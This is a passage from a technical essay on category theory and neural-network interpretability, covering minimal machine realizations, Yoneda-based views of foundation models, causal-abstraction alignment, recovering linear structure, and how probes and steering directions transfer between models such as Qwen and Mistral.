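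Corresponding objects nevertheless have different dimensions over $k$. The line corresponds to a module of dimension 2, and a space of dimension 3 corresponds to a module of dimension 6. Someone who knew only the arrows could work out that each of the last two objects is made up of 3 copies of the smallest nonzero object in its category, but not whether that smallest object has dimension 1 or 2.

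Having a basis isn't preserved either. Every vector space has a basis, but some modules over the 2-by-2 matrices don't. Each basis element contributes a full matrix of four entries, so a finite-dimensional module with a basis has a dimension over $k$ that is a multiple of 4. The module that corresponds to the one-dimensional vector space has dimension 2, so it has no basis.

We can't determine how many neurons each layer of a network has from a diagram of the layers and the maps between them alone. We would also need to know which space of activations each object in the diagram corresponds to.

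### Behaviour and minimal machines

One categorical theorem derives internal states from behaviour. It concerns machines that read a sequence of inputs, change state after each one, and produce an output that depends on the state. A recurrent network is such a machine, and its hidden vector is the state. A machine is a realization of a behaviour if it gives the right output after every input sequence. It is minimal if every state can be reached by some input sequence and any two states give different outputs after at least one continuation.

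We build a minimal machine from a behaviour by treating two input histories as the same state whenever no continuation can distinguish them. Goguen (1972), in *Minimal Realization of Machines in Closed Categories*, generalized this construction from sets to many other categories. Goguen (1972), in *Realization is universal*, states the result as an adjunction in which behaviour, the functor that sends a machine to what it computes, is left adjoint to minimal realization, the functor that sends a behaviour to its smallest machine.

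A left adjoint gives a one-to-one correspondence between two kinds of arrows. Here, if $M$ is a machine whose states are all reachable and $f$ is a behaviour, each way of converting $M$'s outputs into those of $f$ comes from exactly one way of converting $M$'s states into those of the minimal machine for $f$. For example, let $M$ count clock ticks modulo 4 and display the count, and let $f$ report only whether the number of ticks is even or odd. Sending 0 and 2 to "even" and 1 and 3 to "odd" converts the outputs. The minimal machine for $f$ has two states, and the theorem implies that exactly one way of merging $M$'s four states into these two respects the starting state, the ticks and the outputs.

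Any two minimal machines with the same behaviour are therefore isomorphic. Each has exactly one structure-preserving map to the other. Composing these maps in either order gives a structure-preserving map from a machine to itself. The only such map is the identity, so the two maps are inverses.

For a recurrent network with unnecessary states, the theorem guarantees a map onto the minimal machine but no way back. (The theorem of Albertini and Sontag for recurrent networks narrows the isomorphism to reordering and sign flips by also fixing the form of the nonlinear function.)

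### Three minimal machines for one sequence

The minimal machine is unique only within the category we chose. Suppose a machine's only input is a tick, and its output after $n$ ticks is $f(n) = 1 + 2^n$, which gives 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on.

Suppose first that we allow only linear machines. The state is then a vector, each tick multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of its coordinates. To find the smallest possible state space, we write $f(i+j)$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a table, counting from zero:

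$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 5 & 9 & \cdots \\ 3 & 5 & 9 & 17 & \cdots \\ 5 & 9 & 17 & 33 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \end{pmatrix}$$

Row $i$ lists every output from tick $i$ onwards. From the third row on, each row is three times the previous row minus twice the one before it. For instance, $5 = 3 \cdot 3 - 2 \cdot 2$ and $9 = 3 \cdot 5 - 2 \cdot 3$. The top two rows are not multiples of each other, so the table has rank 2, and the minimal linear machine has two coordinates.

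One such machine starts in the state $(1, 1)$, doubles the second coordinate at each tick, and outputs the sum of the coordinates. After $n$ ticks its state is $(1, 2^n)$. Another stores the current and the next output, so it starts at $(2, 3)$ and replaces $(a, b)$ with $(b, 3b - 2a)$ at each tick. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns each state of the doubling machine into the corresponding state of the machine that stores two outputs. Any other minimal linear machine for this sequence is likewise related to these by a change of basis.

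If we allow any set of states and any functions between them, each number of ticks needs its own state, because no two rows of the table are equal. The minimal machine therefore has infinitely many states, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each tick moves it to the next one. This machine has no operation for adding states. The doubling machine visits $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, but no number of ticks takes it to their sum, $(2, 6)$. It still counts as reachable in the linear category, because the states it visits span the plane. As a plain state machine it isn't minimal, because many points of the plane are unreachable.

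A third possibility is to allow affine maps, which can also add a constant. The machine then needs only a single number $q$, which starts at 1, doubles at each tick, and gives the output $q + 1$. Goguen noted that affine machines can be simpler than any linear machine with the same behaviour.

| Maps we allow | Minimal states for $1 + 2^n$ | Unique up to |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | An infinite set with no addition | Relabelling |
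| Linear maps | A plane | Change of basis |
| Affine maps | A line | Change of scale and origin |

The sequence of outputs is the same in every row, and it doesn't require the linear structure in the second row. That structure comes from our decision to consider only linear machines.

The choice of encoding also affects what a probe could find. A network could store the number of ticks as the single activation $n$ or as the pair $(1, 2^n)$. The two sets of visited states are isomorphic as plain state machines, but a linear probe can read $2^n$ only from the second, because no function of the form $an + b$ equals $2^n$ for every $n$.

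### Yoneda and foundation models

A foundation model learns from a large unlabelled dataset by solving a "pretext" task, such as predicting the next word, and people then apply it to other tasks. In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) uses the Yoneda lemma to ask which tasks such a model could solve if it solved the pretext task perfectly.

Yuan builds a category from the model. The objects are inputs, and inputs with the same internal representation count as one object. A rule fixed in advance determines the arrows between two objects by comparing their representations. The Yoneda lemma applies to this category, as it does to every category. Yuan uses arrows out of an object, but the argument is the same with every arrow reversed. The main theorem about prompting is that a model can solve a task with a prompt if and only if the task is representable, meaning that for some prompt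 $P$ the answers for each input $X$ correspond to the arrows from $P$ to $X$. A theorem about fine-tuning, in which an additional network learns from the model's representations, removes this limit but assumes that the additional network learns its part perfectly.

These theorems follow from the definitions, but they don't show that a feature vector (the model's representation of an input) contains what the Yoneda lemma describes. Yuan acknowledges that the vector "is not itself a functor" and introduces a map that assigns to each vector the functor of the object it represents. Yuan then treats the vector and the functor as the same by convention. The vector therefore only labels an object of the category, and its coordinates play no further role.

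The arrows in Yuan's two main constructions contain very little information. For contrastive models, which learn to give similar inputs similar vectors, the only arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is the difference $f(Y) - f(X)$. The difference $f(X) - f(Y)$ undoes it, so every two objects are isomorphic, even a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck. Knowing an object up to isomorphism therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other. If we also keep the numerical value of each difference, we can recover the representation up to a translation, but those values come from the model's own coordinates, not from category theory.

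For language models, Yuan draws one arrow from text $X$ to text $Y$ if adding words to $X$ can produce the model's state for $Y$, and labels it with the model's probabilities for what comes after $Y$. These labels don't affect how the arrows combine. If two language models both keep the states of different texts distinct, their categories are isomorphic, because the arrows show only which texts begin with which others. This holds even if one model is well trained and the other has random weights, so isomorphism of these categories is a much weaker condition than equal behaviour.

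Yuan also proves a theorem intended to explain how models that connect text and images can represent things absent from their training data, such as an avocado-shaped chair. The theorem assumes a translation from text features to image features that is correct for every text in the category, including texts that were not in the training data. It follows from this assumption that the translation preserves the relations between texts. But the theorem does not explain why training on some pairs of texts and images would produce a translation that is correct for the rest.

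In *GAIA*, Mahadevan (2024) proposes a broader categorical framework for generative AI, and warns that the draft may contain errors. The framework uses a metric version of the Yoneda lemma, in which distances replace arrows and the distance from $x$ to $y$ may differ from the distance from $y$ to $x$. The distances between an object and all the others determine it, except that objects at distance zero from each other in both directions count as the same. To apply the lemma, we first need a table of these distances. Calculating them from hidden vectors requires us to have already chosen a geometry for the layer, while distances calculated from output probabilities describe the model's behaviour.

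### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Yuan treats isomorphic objects as equal partly because a deep network can, in practice, easily learn the map between them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens if interpretability researchers are equally permissive about maps.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. For example, one algorithm for deciding whether $(x_1 = x_2)$ has the same truth value as $(x_3 = x_4)$ computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. To test a network for this algorithm, researchers look for an invertible alignment map from a hidden layer to new coordinates, in which one block of coordinates stands for each equality. They run the network on one input, replace a block with its value from another input, map the vector back to the hidden layer,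 and run the remaining layers. If both equalities held for the original input, and the block for the first equality is replaced with its value from an input where $x_1 \neq x_2$, the network's answer should change from "yes" to "no". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would.

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it, if any invertible map is allowed in each layer and some further conditions hold. The set of possible inputs must be finite or countably infinite, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for each output, every layer must have some hidden vector that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, with at least one to spare in each layer.

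This is because each hidden vector then identifies its input. The alignment map can compute the algorithm's variable from the hidden vector and write it into one coordinate, while the spare coordinate holds the rest of the information. After a replacement, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's answer and produce a hidden vector that makes the network output it. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the alignment is no evidence that the network does. For instance, a network for modular addition that met the conditions would align with both the Clock and the Pizza algorithm.

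The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so the researchers also trained some. They compared linear maps (rotations and reflections) with nonlinear ones (reversible neural networks). In small networks trained on the equality task, nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, while the accuracy of linear maps fell sharply in the third. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer stored the equalities there. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map was more than 80 per cent accurate in the first layer, on a task where chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

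They then tested the Pythia language models on the name-completion task that Sun and Toneva also used. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. With nonlinear alignment maps, however, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100 per cent alignment. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They don't solve it, so the alignment map must have supplied the solution.

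For the equality task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that first copies $x_1$ and then computes the answer directly, but accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, since further tests suggested that the hidden layers did contain $x_1$. Accuracy was also low when they trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. A map that had captured a general mechanism should have transferred, so this kind of test may separate real explanations from memorized ones.

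Restricting the maps to linear ones also helped. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a sufficiently complex nonlinear map aligned almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, though it was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference.

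## How can linear structure be recovered from a categorical description?

Linear maps and probes only make sense if we can add activation vectors, and a description in terms of objects and arrows doesn't include addition. We can recover it in three main ways: from how arrows combine, from tables of which words occur in which contexts, and from the scores of a family of probes. Each works under certain conditions but starts from something that already has an addition operation.

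### Addition from products and coproducts

A product of two objects $X$ and $Y$ is an object with an arrow to each of them, such that any pair of arrows from an object $Z$ to $X$ and to $Y$ factors through exactly one arrow from $Z$ to the product. A coproduct reverses the arrows. It has an arrow from each of $X$ and $Y$, and any pair of arrows from $X$ and from $Y$ to an object $Z$ factors through exactly one arrow from the coproduct to $Z$.

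For sets, the product is the set of all pairs and the coproduct is the disjoint union. Sets with 2 and 3 elements therefore have a product with 6 elements and a coproduct with 5. For vector spaces and linear maps, the product and coproduct of two spaces are the same space. The plane is the product of two lines because a linear map into it consists of two coordinates, which we can choose separately. It is also their coproduct because a linear map out of it is determined by its values at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

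An object that is both, in a compatible way, is a biproduct, written $X \oplus Y$. In a category with biproducts, we can define the sum of two arrows $f$ and $g$ from $X$ to $Y$ using composition alone:

$$f + g = \nabla \circ (f \oplus g) \circ \Delta$$

The arrow $\Delta$ duplicates the input, $f \oplus g$ applies $f$ to one copy and $g$ to the other, and $\nabla$ merges the results. $\nabla$ is the only arrow that sends both $(y, 0)$ and $(0, y)$ to $y$ for every $y$, so when the arrows are linear maps, $\nabla(y, y') = y + y'$.

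We can check the formula on the matrices

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $I$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, the three steps are

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & I \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 \\ 0 & g \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} I \\ I \end{pmatrix} = f + g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, duplication gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, applying $f$ and $g$ gives $(3, 7, 1, 1)$, and merging gives $(4, 8)$.

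The formula also lets us add vectors, since a vector $v$ corresponds to the linear map from the line that sends 1 to $v$. Multiplying by a number is a map from the line to itself, so composing with it scales the vector. None of this gives us coordinates, because a change of basis preserves all these relations.

### Why the formula fails for nonlinear networks

If we also allow ReLU networks as arrows, the plane is still the product of two lines but no longer their coproduct. Both

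$$x + y \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + y + \min\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\big)$$

send $(x, 0)$ to $x$ and $(0, y)$ to $y$, and a ReLU network can compute either, because $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. For the input $(3, 4)$ the first gives 7 and the second gives 10. The rule for merging therefore no longer singles out addition.

We could instead define the sum of two networks by adding their outputs. But Bushelli and Pascoe show that applying another network $h$ to the sum doesn't generally give the sum of $h \circ f$ and $h \circ g$. Suppose $f$ gives $(0, 3)$ and $g$ gives $(1, 0)$ on the same input, and let $h(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2y)$. Adding first gives $h(1, 3) = 0$, but applying $h$ first gives $h(0, 3) + h(1, 0) = 1$.

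One way to recover linear structure is to replace each space with a space of functions on it. A network $\varphi$ from $Y$ to $X$ turns each function $u$ on $X$ into the function $u \circ \varphi$ on $Y$. This operation is linear even when $\varphi$ isn't, because $(u + v) \circ \varphi = u \circ \varphi + v \circ \varphi$. With a suitable choice of functions, different networks give different linear operators.

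The function spaces have to be large enough to contain the functions produced by composing with each map. Polynomials of degree at most 2 aren't enough, because composing the polynomial $t$ with ReLU gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, which isn't a polynomial. Bushelli and Pascoe state that every map gives an operator between the chosen function spaces if those spaces meet a compatibility condition, and they list polynomials as an example. But their condition constrains only the spaces, so it doesn't exclude this case. Allowing all continuous functions solves the problem but makes the function spaces infinite-dimensional.

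This method also doesn't recover the original layer's addition. Suppose we describe each point on a line by its values under the functions 1, $t$ and $t^2$. The points 2 and 3 become $(1, 2, 4)$ and $(1, 3, 9)$, whose sum is $(2, 5, 13)$, but the point 5 becomes $(1, 5, 25)$. The new addition comes from the real numbers, where the functions take their values.

### Reading one table in two ways

Word embeddings also replace a set that has no addition with functions on that set. A vocabulary starts as a list of words. If we give each word its own coordinate axis, every pair of words is perpendicular, whatever the words mean. A table of how often words occur in different contexts adds information about meaning. *The structure of meaning in language* (Bradley, Gastaldi and Terilla, 2023) compares treating the entries of such a table as real numbers with treating them as truth values.

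Take three words and three contexts, with a 1 wherever the word occurs in the context:

| | "eat the ..." | "buy the ..." | "feed the ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |

First, treat the entries as real numbers and call the table $M$. If we give each word a weight, we can give each context the total weight of the words that occur in it. We can then go back, giving each word the total weight of its contexts. A singular value $\sigma$ comes with a list $u$ of word weights and a list $v$ of context weights that satisfy

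$$M^{\top} u = \sigma v, \qquad M v = \sigma u$$

For example, the word weights $(1, 0, -1)$ give the contexts "eat", "buy" and "feed" the weights 1, 0 and −1. Mapping these context weights back to the words gives $(1, 0, -1)$ again, so the two sets of weights are a pair of singular vectors with $\sigma = 1$. This pair contrasts food with things that people feed. The largest singular value is about 2.41, with the weights $(1, \sqrt{2}, 1)$ for both words and contexts, and the smallest is about 0.41.

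To get two-dimensional embeddings, we drop the smallest singular value, scale the other two singular vectors for words to length 1, and multiply each by its singular value. This gives about $(1.21, 0.71)$ for "apple", $(1.71, 0)$ for "chicken" and $(1.21, -0.71)$ for "dog". The sum of the vectors for "apple" and "dog" points in exactly the same direction as the vector for "chicken".

Now treat the entries as truth values. For a set of words, we collect the contexts that all of them share, and for a set of contexts, the words that occur in all of them. Starting from "apple", we get the contexts "eat" and "buy", then the words "apple" and "chicken", and then the same two contexts again. A pair of sets that determine each other in this way is called a formal concept. The table has four:

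| Words | Contexts |
|---|---|
| apple, chicken, dog | buy |
| apple, chicken | eat, buy |
| chicken, dog | buy, feed |
| chicken | eat, buy, feed |

These concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them and a most general concept below them. The concept that contains only "chicken" is below both the concept of food and the concept of things people feed. The lattice therefore represents a chicken as both food and something people feed, whereas the embeddings place it halfway between the two.

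The lattice has no sums or differences, and it doesn't depend on how often a word occurs. If "apple" occurred ten times as often in each of its contexts, the lattice would stay the same, but "apple" would have almost all the weight in the first singular vector.

In category theory, the lattice is a simple case of the Isbell adjunction, which applies the same back-and-forth construction to tables whose entries are sets. The singular vectors are only analogous to formal concepts. One round trip from any set of words produces a formal concept, but in the linear case repeated round trips move most lists of weights closer to the first singular vector. Bradley and colleagues explain that the structure of the functions on a set comes essentially from the structure of their values. We get a vector space from the table only if we treat its entries as numbers that we can add and multiply.

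### Tables from real text

Bradley and colleagues applied both methods to English Wikipedia, using the 40 most frequent characters as "words" and the characters on either side as contexts. The first singular vector separated digits from letters, and the second separated vowels from everything else. The formal concepts containing "a" included the sets {a, e, i, é} and {a, o, u}.

They repeated this with the 1,000 most frequent words in a corpus of British English. The singular vectors distinguished numbers, verbs and place names, among other groups. One formal concept containing "could" was a nearly complete list of English modal verbs, and another was the set {could, did, do}.

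The results depend on how we prepare the table. Bradley and colleagues converted probabilities to truth values by replacing those above a cut-off with 1 and the rest with 0, so a different cut-off could give a different lattice. They took square roots of the entries and centred them before computing the singular vectors for characters.

Earlier research showed that a common method of training word embeddings implicitly factorizes a table whose entries measure how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Much of the vectors' structure therefore comes from statistics of the text rather than from anything special about neural networks. But, as with the log-odds of a softmax model, the table determines the vectors at best up to an invertible linear map.

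### Texts as objects, probabilities as arrows

*An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) uses probabilities without a cut-off. Its objects are texts, and it replaces the set of arrows from text $x$ to text $y$ with a single number, the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that $y$ extends $x$. In the paper's illustrative example, this probability is 0.02 from "red" to "red firetruck" and 0.00001 from "red" to "red idea". If $y$ doesn't contain $x$, it is 0. A category with numbers or other structures in place of sets of arrows is called an enriched category.

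Composing two extensions multiplies their probabilities. If "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02, and that extends to "red firetruck stopped" with probability 0.1, then "red" extends to the whole text with probability 0.002. A language model's output probabilities provide these values, so two behaviourally equivalent models give the same category.

Following the Yoneda lemma, Bradley and colleagues propose that the meaning of $x$ is the function that assigns $\pi(c \mid x)$ to every text $c$. At each text, the function for "red or blue" then takes the larger of the values for "red" and "blue", and the function for "red and blue" takes the smaller.

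Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns it into a distance. "Red firetruck" is then about 3.9 from "red", and "red idea" is about 11.5 from it. Multiplying probabilities becomes adding distances, and taking the larger probability becomes taking the smaller distance. Meanings are now functions with values between 0 and infinity, and Bradley and colleagues show that they form a semi-tropical module. This resembles a vector space, except that taking the minimum replaces addition and adding a constant replaces multiplication by a number:

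$$(f \oplus g)(c) = \min\{f(c), g(c)\}, \qquad (s \odot f)(c) = f(c) + s$$

(Here $\oplus$ combines two functions and doesn't denote a biproduct.)

For example, Bradley and colleagues suggest combining the meanings of "he" and "she" in this way to get a gender-neutral pronoun. If a text is at distance 2 from one and 5 from the other, it is at distance 2 from the combination.

The minimum has no inverse. If we know that the smaller of two distances is 2 and that one of them is 2, the other could be any number from 2 upwards. A semi-tropical module therefore has no counterpart to the vector difference between "king" and "queen", so it can't represent a concept as a direction in the usual sense. The nearest operation is truncated subtraction, which replaces negative results with zero, so $2 - 5$ gives 0.

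A word-context table treated in the same way would need no cut-off. This version of matrix multiplication takes the largest of a set of truncated differences, instead of adding up products as ordinary matrix multiplication does. Its results would again have maxima and minima where a vector space has sums.

Tropical geometry studies shapes defined by maxima and sums. It may be connected to neural networks, since ReLU networks compute functions built from the same operations. Bradley and colleagues wonder whether this connection could help explain how language models learn meaning, but they describe the idea as speculative.

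### Turning phrases into matrices

*Language Modeling with Reduced Densities* (Bradley and Vlassopoulos, 2020) gives a functor from a category of this kind to linear operators. It assigns each phrase $s$ a matrix with a row and a column for every word that could come next. If $p(c\,s\,a)$ is the probability of a sentence made up of preceding words $c$, the phrase $s$ and the final word $a$, then the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is

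$$\sum_c \sqrt{p(c\,s\,a)\; p(c\,s\,b)}$$

Each diagonal entry is the probability that $s$ occurs and is followed by a particular word. The other entries measure how much two next words share the same preceding text.

Bradley and Vlassopoulos illustrate this with five equally likely sentences: "small black dog barks", "small white dog barks", "big black dog runs", "big white cat runs" and "small black cat runs". With "barks" first and "runs" second, the matrices for "dog", "black dog" and "white dog" satisfy

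$$\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries of a phrase's matrix add up to the phrase's probability, which is 3/5 for "dog" and 2/5 for "black dog". Dividing the second by the first gives 2/3, the probability that a dog in these sentences is black. The functor preserves these probabilities.

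The matrices alone don't determine the arrows. In the example, "small black dog" and "small white dog" have the same matrix, because each occurs once and is followed by "barks". Only the first contains "black dog", so the arrow from "black dog" to "small black dog" should have a probability of 1/2, and the arrow to "small white dog" should have a probability of 0. We have to check the phrases to know which probability is correct.

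Bradley and Vlassopoulos also build in the linear structure from the start, by making every word a basis vector so that they can form weighted sums of words. This gives a useful linear description of a model's behaviour, but we can't infer from it how the model's hidden layers represent phrases.

### What a family of probes can see

Lee and Kondor prove that if the linear probes on two models give the same set of scores, the parts of the hidden layers that those probes can detect are the same vector space. This holds even if the models have different widths and outputs.

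Suppose model $i$ has hidden vectors $h_i(x)$ in a finite-dimensional space $H_i$, and let $V_i$ be a vector space of linear probes on $H_i$. A probe $\ell$ gives each input $x$ the score $\ell(h_i(x))$. The theorem assumes that the two models' probes produce the same vector space $C$ of score functions, and that no nonzero probe gives every input a score of zero, since such a probe would be redundant.

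Let $K_i$ be the set of directions that don't affect the score of any probe in $V_i$. In the quotient $H_i/K_i$, two hidden-layer vectors count as equal if every probe gives them the same score. Lee and Kondor call this the probe-visible quotient. The dual space $C^*$ consists of all linear functions from $C$ to numbers, such as evaluation at a fixed input $x$, which sends a score function $c$ to $c(x)$. By the theorem, both quotients are isomorphic to $C^*$ through maps that don't depend on a choice of basis.

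To prove this, take one of the models and omit its subscript. Each score function $c$ in $C$ comes from exactly one probe, which we can call $\ell_c$. At least one exists by the definition of $C$. If there were two, their difference would be a nonzero probe that gave zero for every input. The probe $\ell_c$ also depends linearly on $c$. For every hidden vector $v$ we can therefore define an element $Q(v)$ of $C^*$ by

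$$Q(v)(c) = \ell_c(v)$$

Since probes are linear, $Q$ is a linear map from $H$ to $C^*$. It sends $v$ to zero exactly when every probe is zero on $v$, that is, when $v$ is in $K$. So $Q$ gives a one-to-one map from $H/K$ to $C^*$.

The last step is to show that this map reaches all of $C^*$. If it didn't, some nonzero $c$ would satisfy $Q(v)(c) = 0$ for every $v$, because $C$ is finite-dimensional. Then $\ell_c(v)$ would be zero for every $v$, so $\ell_c$ and $c$ would both be zero, which contradicts $c$ being nonzero.

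For a hidden vector that comes from an input, we get $Q(h(x))(c) = \ell_c(h(x)) = c(x)$. Both models therefore send the input $x$ to the same element of $C^*$, namely evaluation at $x$. Going from one quotient to $C^*$ and back to the other matches the two models' representations of every input. No other linear map does this, because the evaluations span $C^*$. (If they didn't, some nonzero $c$ would be zero for every input.)

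The theorem applies to the two networks with hidden vectors $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, x_2)$ if the probes read only multiples of the first coordinate, even though no invertible map relates their hidden layers. The ignored directions in both networks then lie along the second axis, and both quotients are lines. If we also allow a probe for $x_2$ on the second network, the sets of scores no longer match and the theorem doesn't apply.

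Linear structure comes from the space of scores that probes assign to inputs. If each probe gave only a yes or a no, we couldn't add the answers, and a table of inputs against probes would give a lattice of formal concepts instead. Behaviourally equivalent networks have the same space of scores at the final layer, where logits or log-odds are themselves linear scores. At earlier layers, we have to assume that the scores match or test whether they do.

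### Moving probes from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor used the theorem to transfer probes between language models. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, including ones for toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training). They stacked the probes into a matrix $W$, so the ignored directions are the vectors that $W$ sends to zero. They then aligned the quotients using both models' activations on the same unlabelled texts, and tested the transferred probes on labelled examples. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

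| Concept | Original Qwen-7B | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random-initialization control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Sentiment detection transferred to Mistral almost perfectly, but jailbreak detection fell from 0.974 to 0.669. Lee and Kondor conclude that probes are only partly portable between model families, and that a transferred probe needs further validation before anyone relies on it. Mistral may not represent jailbreaking by a linear score that matches Qwen's, or the alignment texts may not have captured the match. Training a jailbreak probe directly on Mistral would help distinguish these explanations, since good performance would show that Mistral represents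 the concept linearly.

In another test, they used the transferred probes to choose the best of eight answers Mistral generated for each prompt. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 5 per cent.

By design, the quotient discards concepts that the original probes don't cover. Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of one set of probes and then transferred a probe for them to Mistral. The probe scored 0.677 when transferred through the quotient and 0.929 when transferred through a linear map between the full hidden layers. They count the lower score as an advantage because the quotient reveals which concepts lack coverage. The higher score shows that the two models share more linear structure than this set of probes could detect.

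Closely related probes can weaken the guarantee in the approximate version of the theorem, which divides the mismatch between the models' scores by the smallest nonzero singular value of $W$. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing probe makes that value small while hardly enlarging the space the probes can detect.

### Is there a route without a linear ingredient?

Biproducts give a formula for adding arrows that uses only composition, but it returns whatever kind of addition the arrows already have. For example, the arrows between sets can be relations, such as the one between words and the contexts they occur in. The disjoint union of two sets is then both their product and their coproduct, and the formula adds two relations by giving the relation that holds whenever either of them does. Adding a relation to itself changes nothing, so this addition has no subtraction. To get real vector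 spaces, we need a category whose arrows already behave like real matrices.

Distances come closest to an exception. In Euclidean space, the midpoint of two points a and b is the only point whose distance from each is half the distance between them, so distances alone determine midpoints. Once an origin is chosen, they also determine addition, because the sum of a and b is the point whose midpoint with the origin is the midpoint of a and b.

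This works only if the distances obey Euclidean geometry. The distances that continuation probabilities define between texts don't, since "red firetruck" is about 3.9 from "red" but "red" is infinitely far from "red firetruck". Fisher-Rao distances between output distributions are measured on a sphere, where this construction doesn't give a vector space. Ordinary distances between hidden vectors are Euclidean, but only because we calculate them by subtracting the vectors' coordinates.

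## Are activation directions determined by input-output behaviour?

Interpretability researchers often speak of "the honesty direction" or "the refusal direction", as if a model had exactly one of each. Whether behaviour determines such a direction depends on what we can observe and how much of the behaviour has to match.

Someone who sees only a network's outputs can't recover a direction's coordinates. For any two nonzero vectors in a hidden layer, some invertible matrix turns one into the other, and if the later layers compensate, the outputs stay the same. But if we have two equivalent networks and know the matrix that relates their hidden layers, every direction in one has exactly one counterpart in the other. If we instead add vectors to the activations of a single network, several vectors may have the same effect. Usually only one vector changes every logit in a given way on every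 prompt, but many vectors raise a single score, such as the formality of the text, by the same amount.

### How directions change with the coordinates

Suppose the second network's hidden vectors are $h' = Ah$ and its later layers compensate for $A$. A steering vector $v$ and a probe with weights $w$ then have different counterparts in the second network:

$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w, \qquad w' \cdot v' = w \cdot v$$

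A steering vector therefore raises a probe's score by the same amount in both networks. Linear relations also hold in both, so if one steering vector is the sum of two others, its counterpart in the other network is the sum of their counterparts.

The cosine between two steering vectors generally changes. If the two vectors are perpendicular, their counterparts could have any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, depending on $A$.

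Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's weights to the activations, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. As with adding an unembedding, this is generally a different intervention in each network. Adding the first network's probe $w$ to its activations corresponds to adding $Aw$ in the second network, but the second network's probe is $A^{-\top} w$.

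How a direction changes when the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$ depends on the method that produced it. The difference between the mean activations for two sets of prompts, $\Delta\mu$, becomes $A\Delta\mu$, so it transforms like a steering vector. Fisher's discriminant, a standard way to separate two classes, is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of the activations. It becomes $A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, so it transforms like a probe. The first principal component generally transforms in neither way, because stretching the space can change which direction has the greatest variance.

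Several common claims and methods depend on cosines or lengths, though most have a counterpart that gives the same result in any linear coordinates.

| Claim or method that depends on cosines or lengths | Counterpart that doesn't |
|---|---|
| Two concepts are independent because their vectors are nearly perpendicular | Steering towards one concept leaves the other's probe score unchanged |
| Two methods found the same direction because the cosine is 0.9 | The two vectors are exactly parallel, or have the same effects |
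| Erasing a concept by subtracting $(v \cdot h)\,v$ from $h$, with $v$ of length 1 | Subtracting $\dfrac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot v}\,v$, with a separate probe $w$ |
| Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length | Comparing it with a random vector scaled to change the outputs equally |

Some methods for moving steering vectors between models also rely on cosines. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a shared dictionary in which each feature has one vector in each model. To translate a steering vector, it selects the features whose vectors in the first model have the highest cosines with the steering vector, then averages those features' vectors in the second model, weighted by the cosines. Rewriting the first model in other coordinates could therefore change the translation.

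### Steering vectors that seem interchangeable

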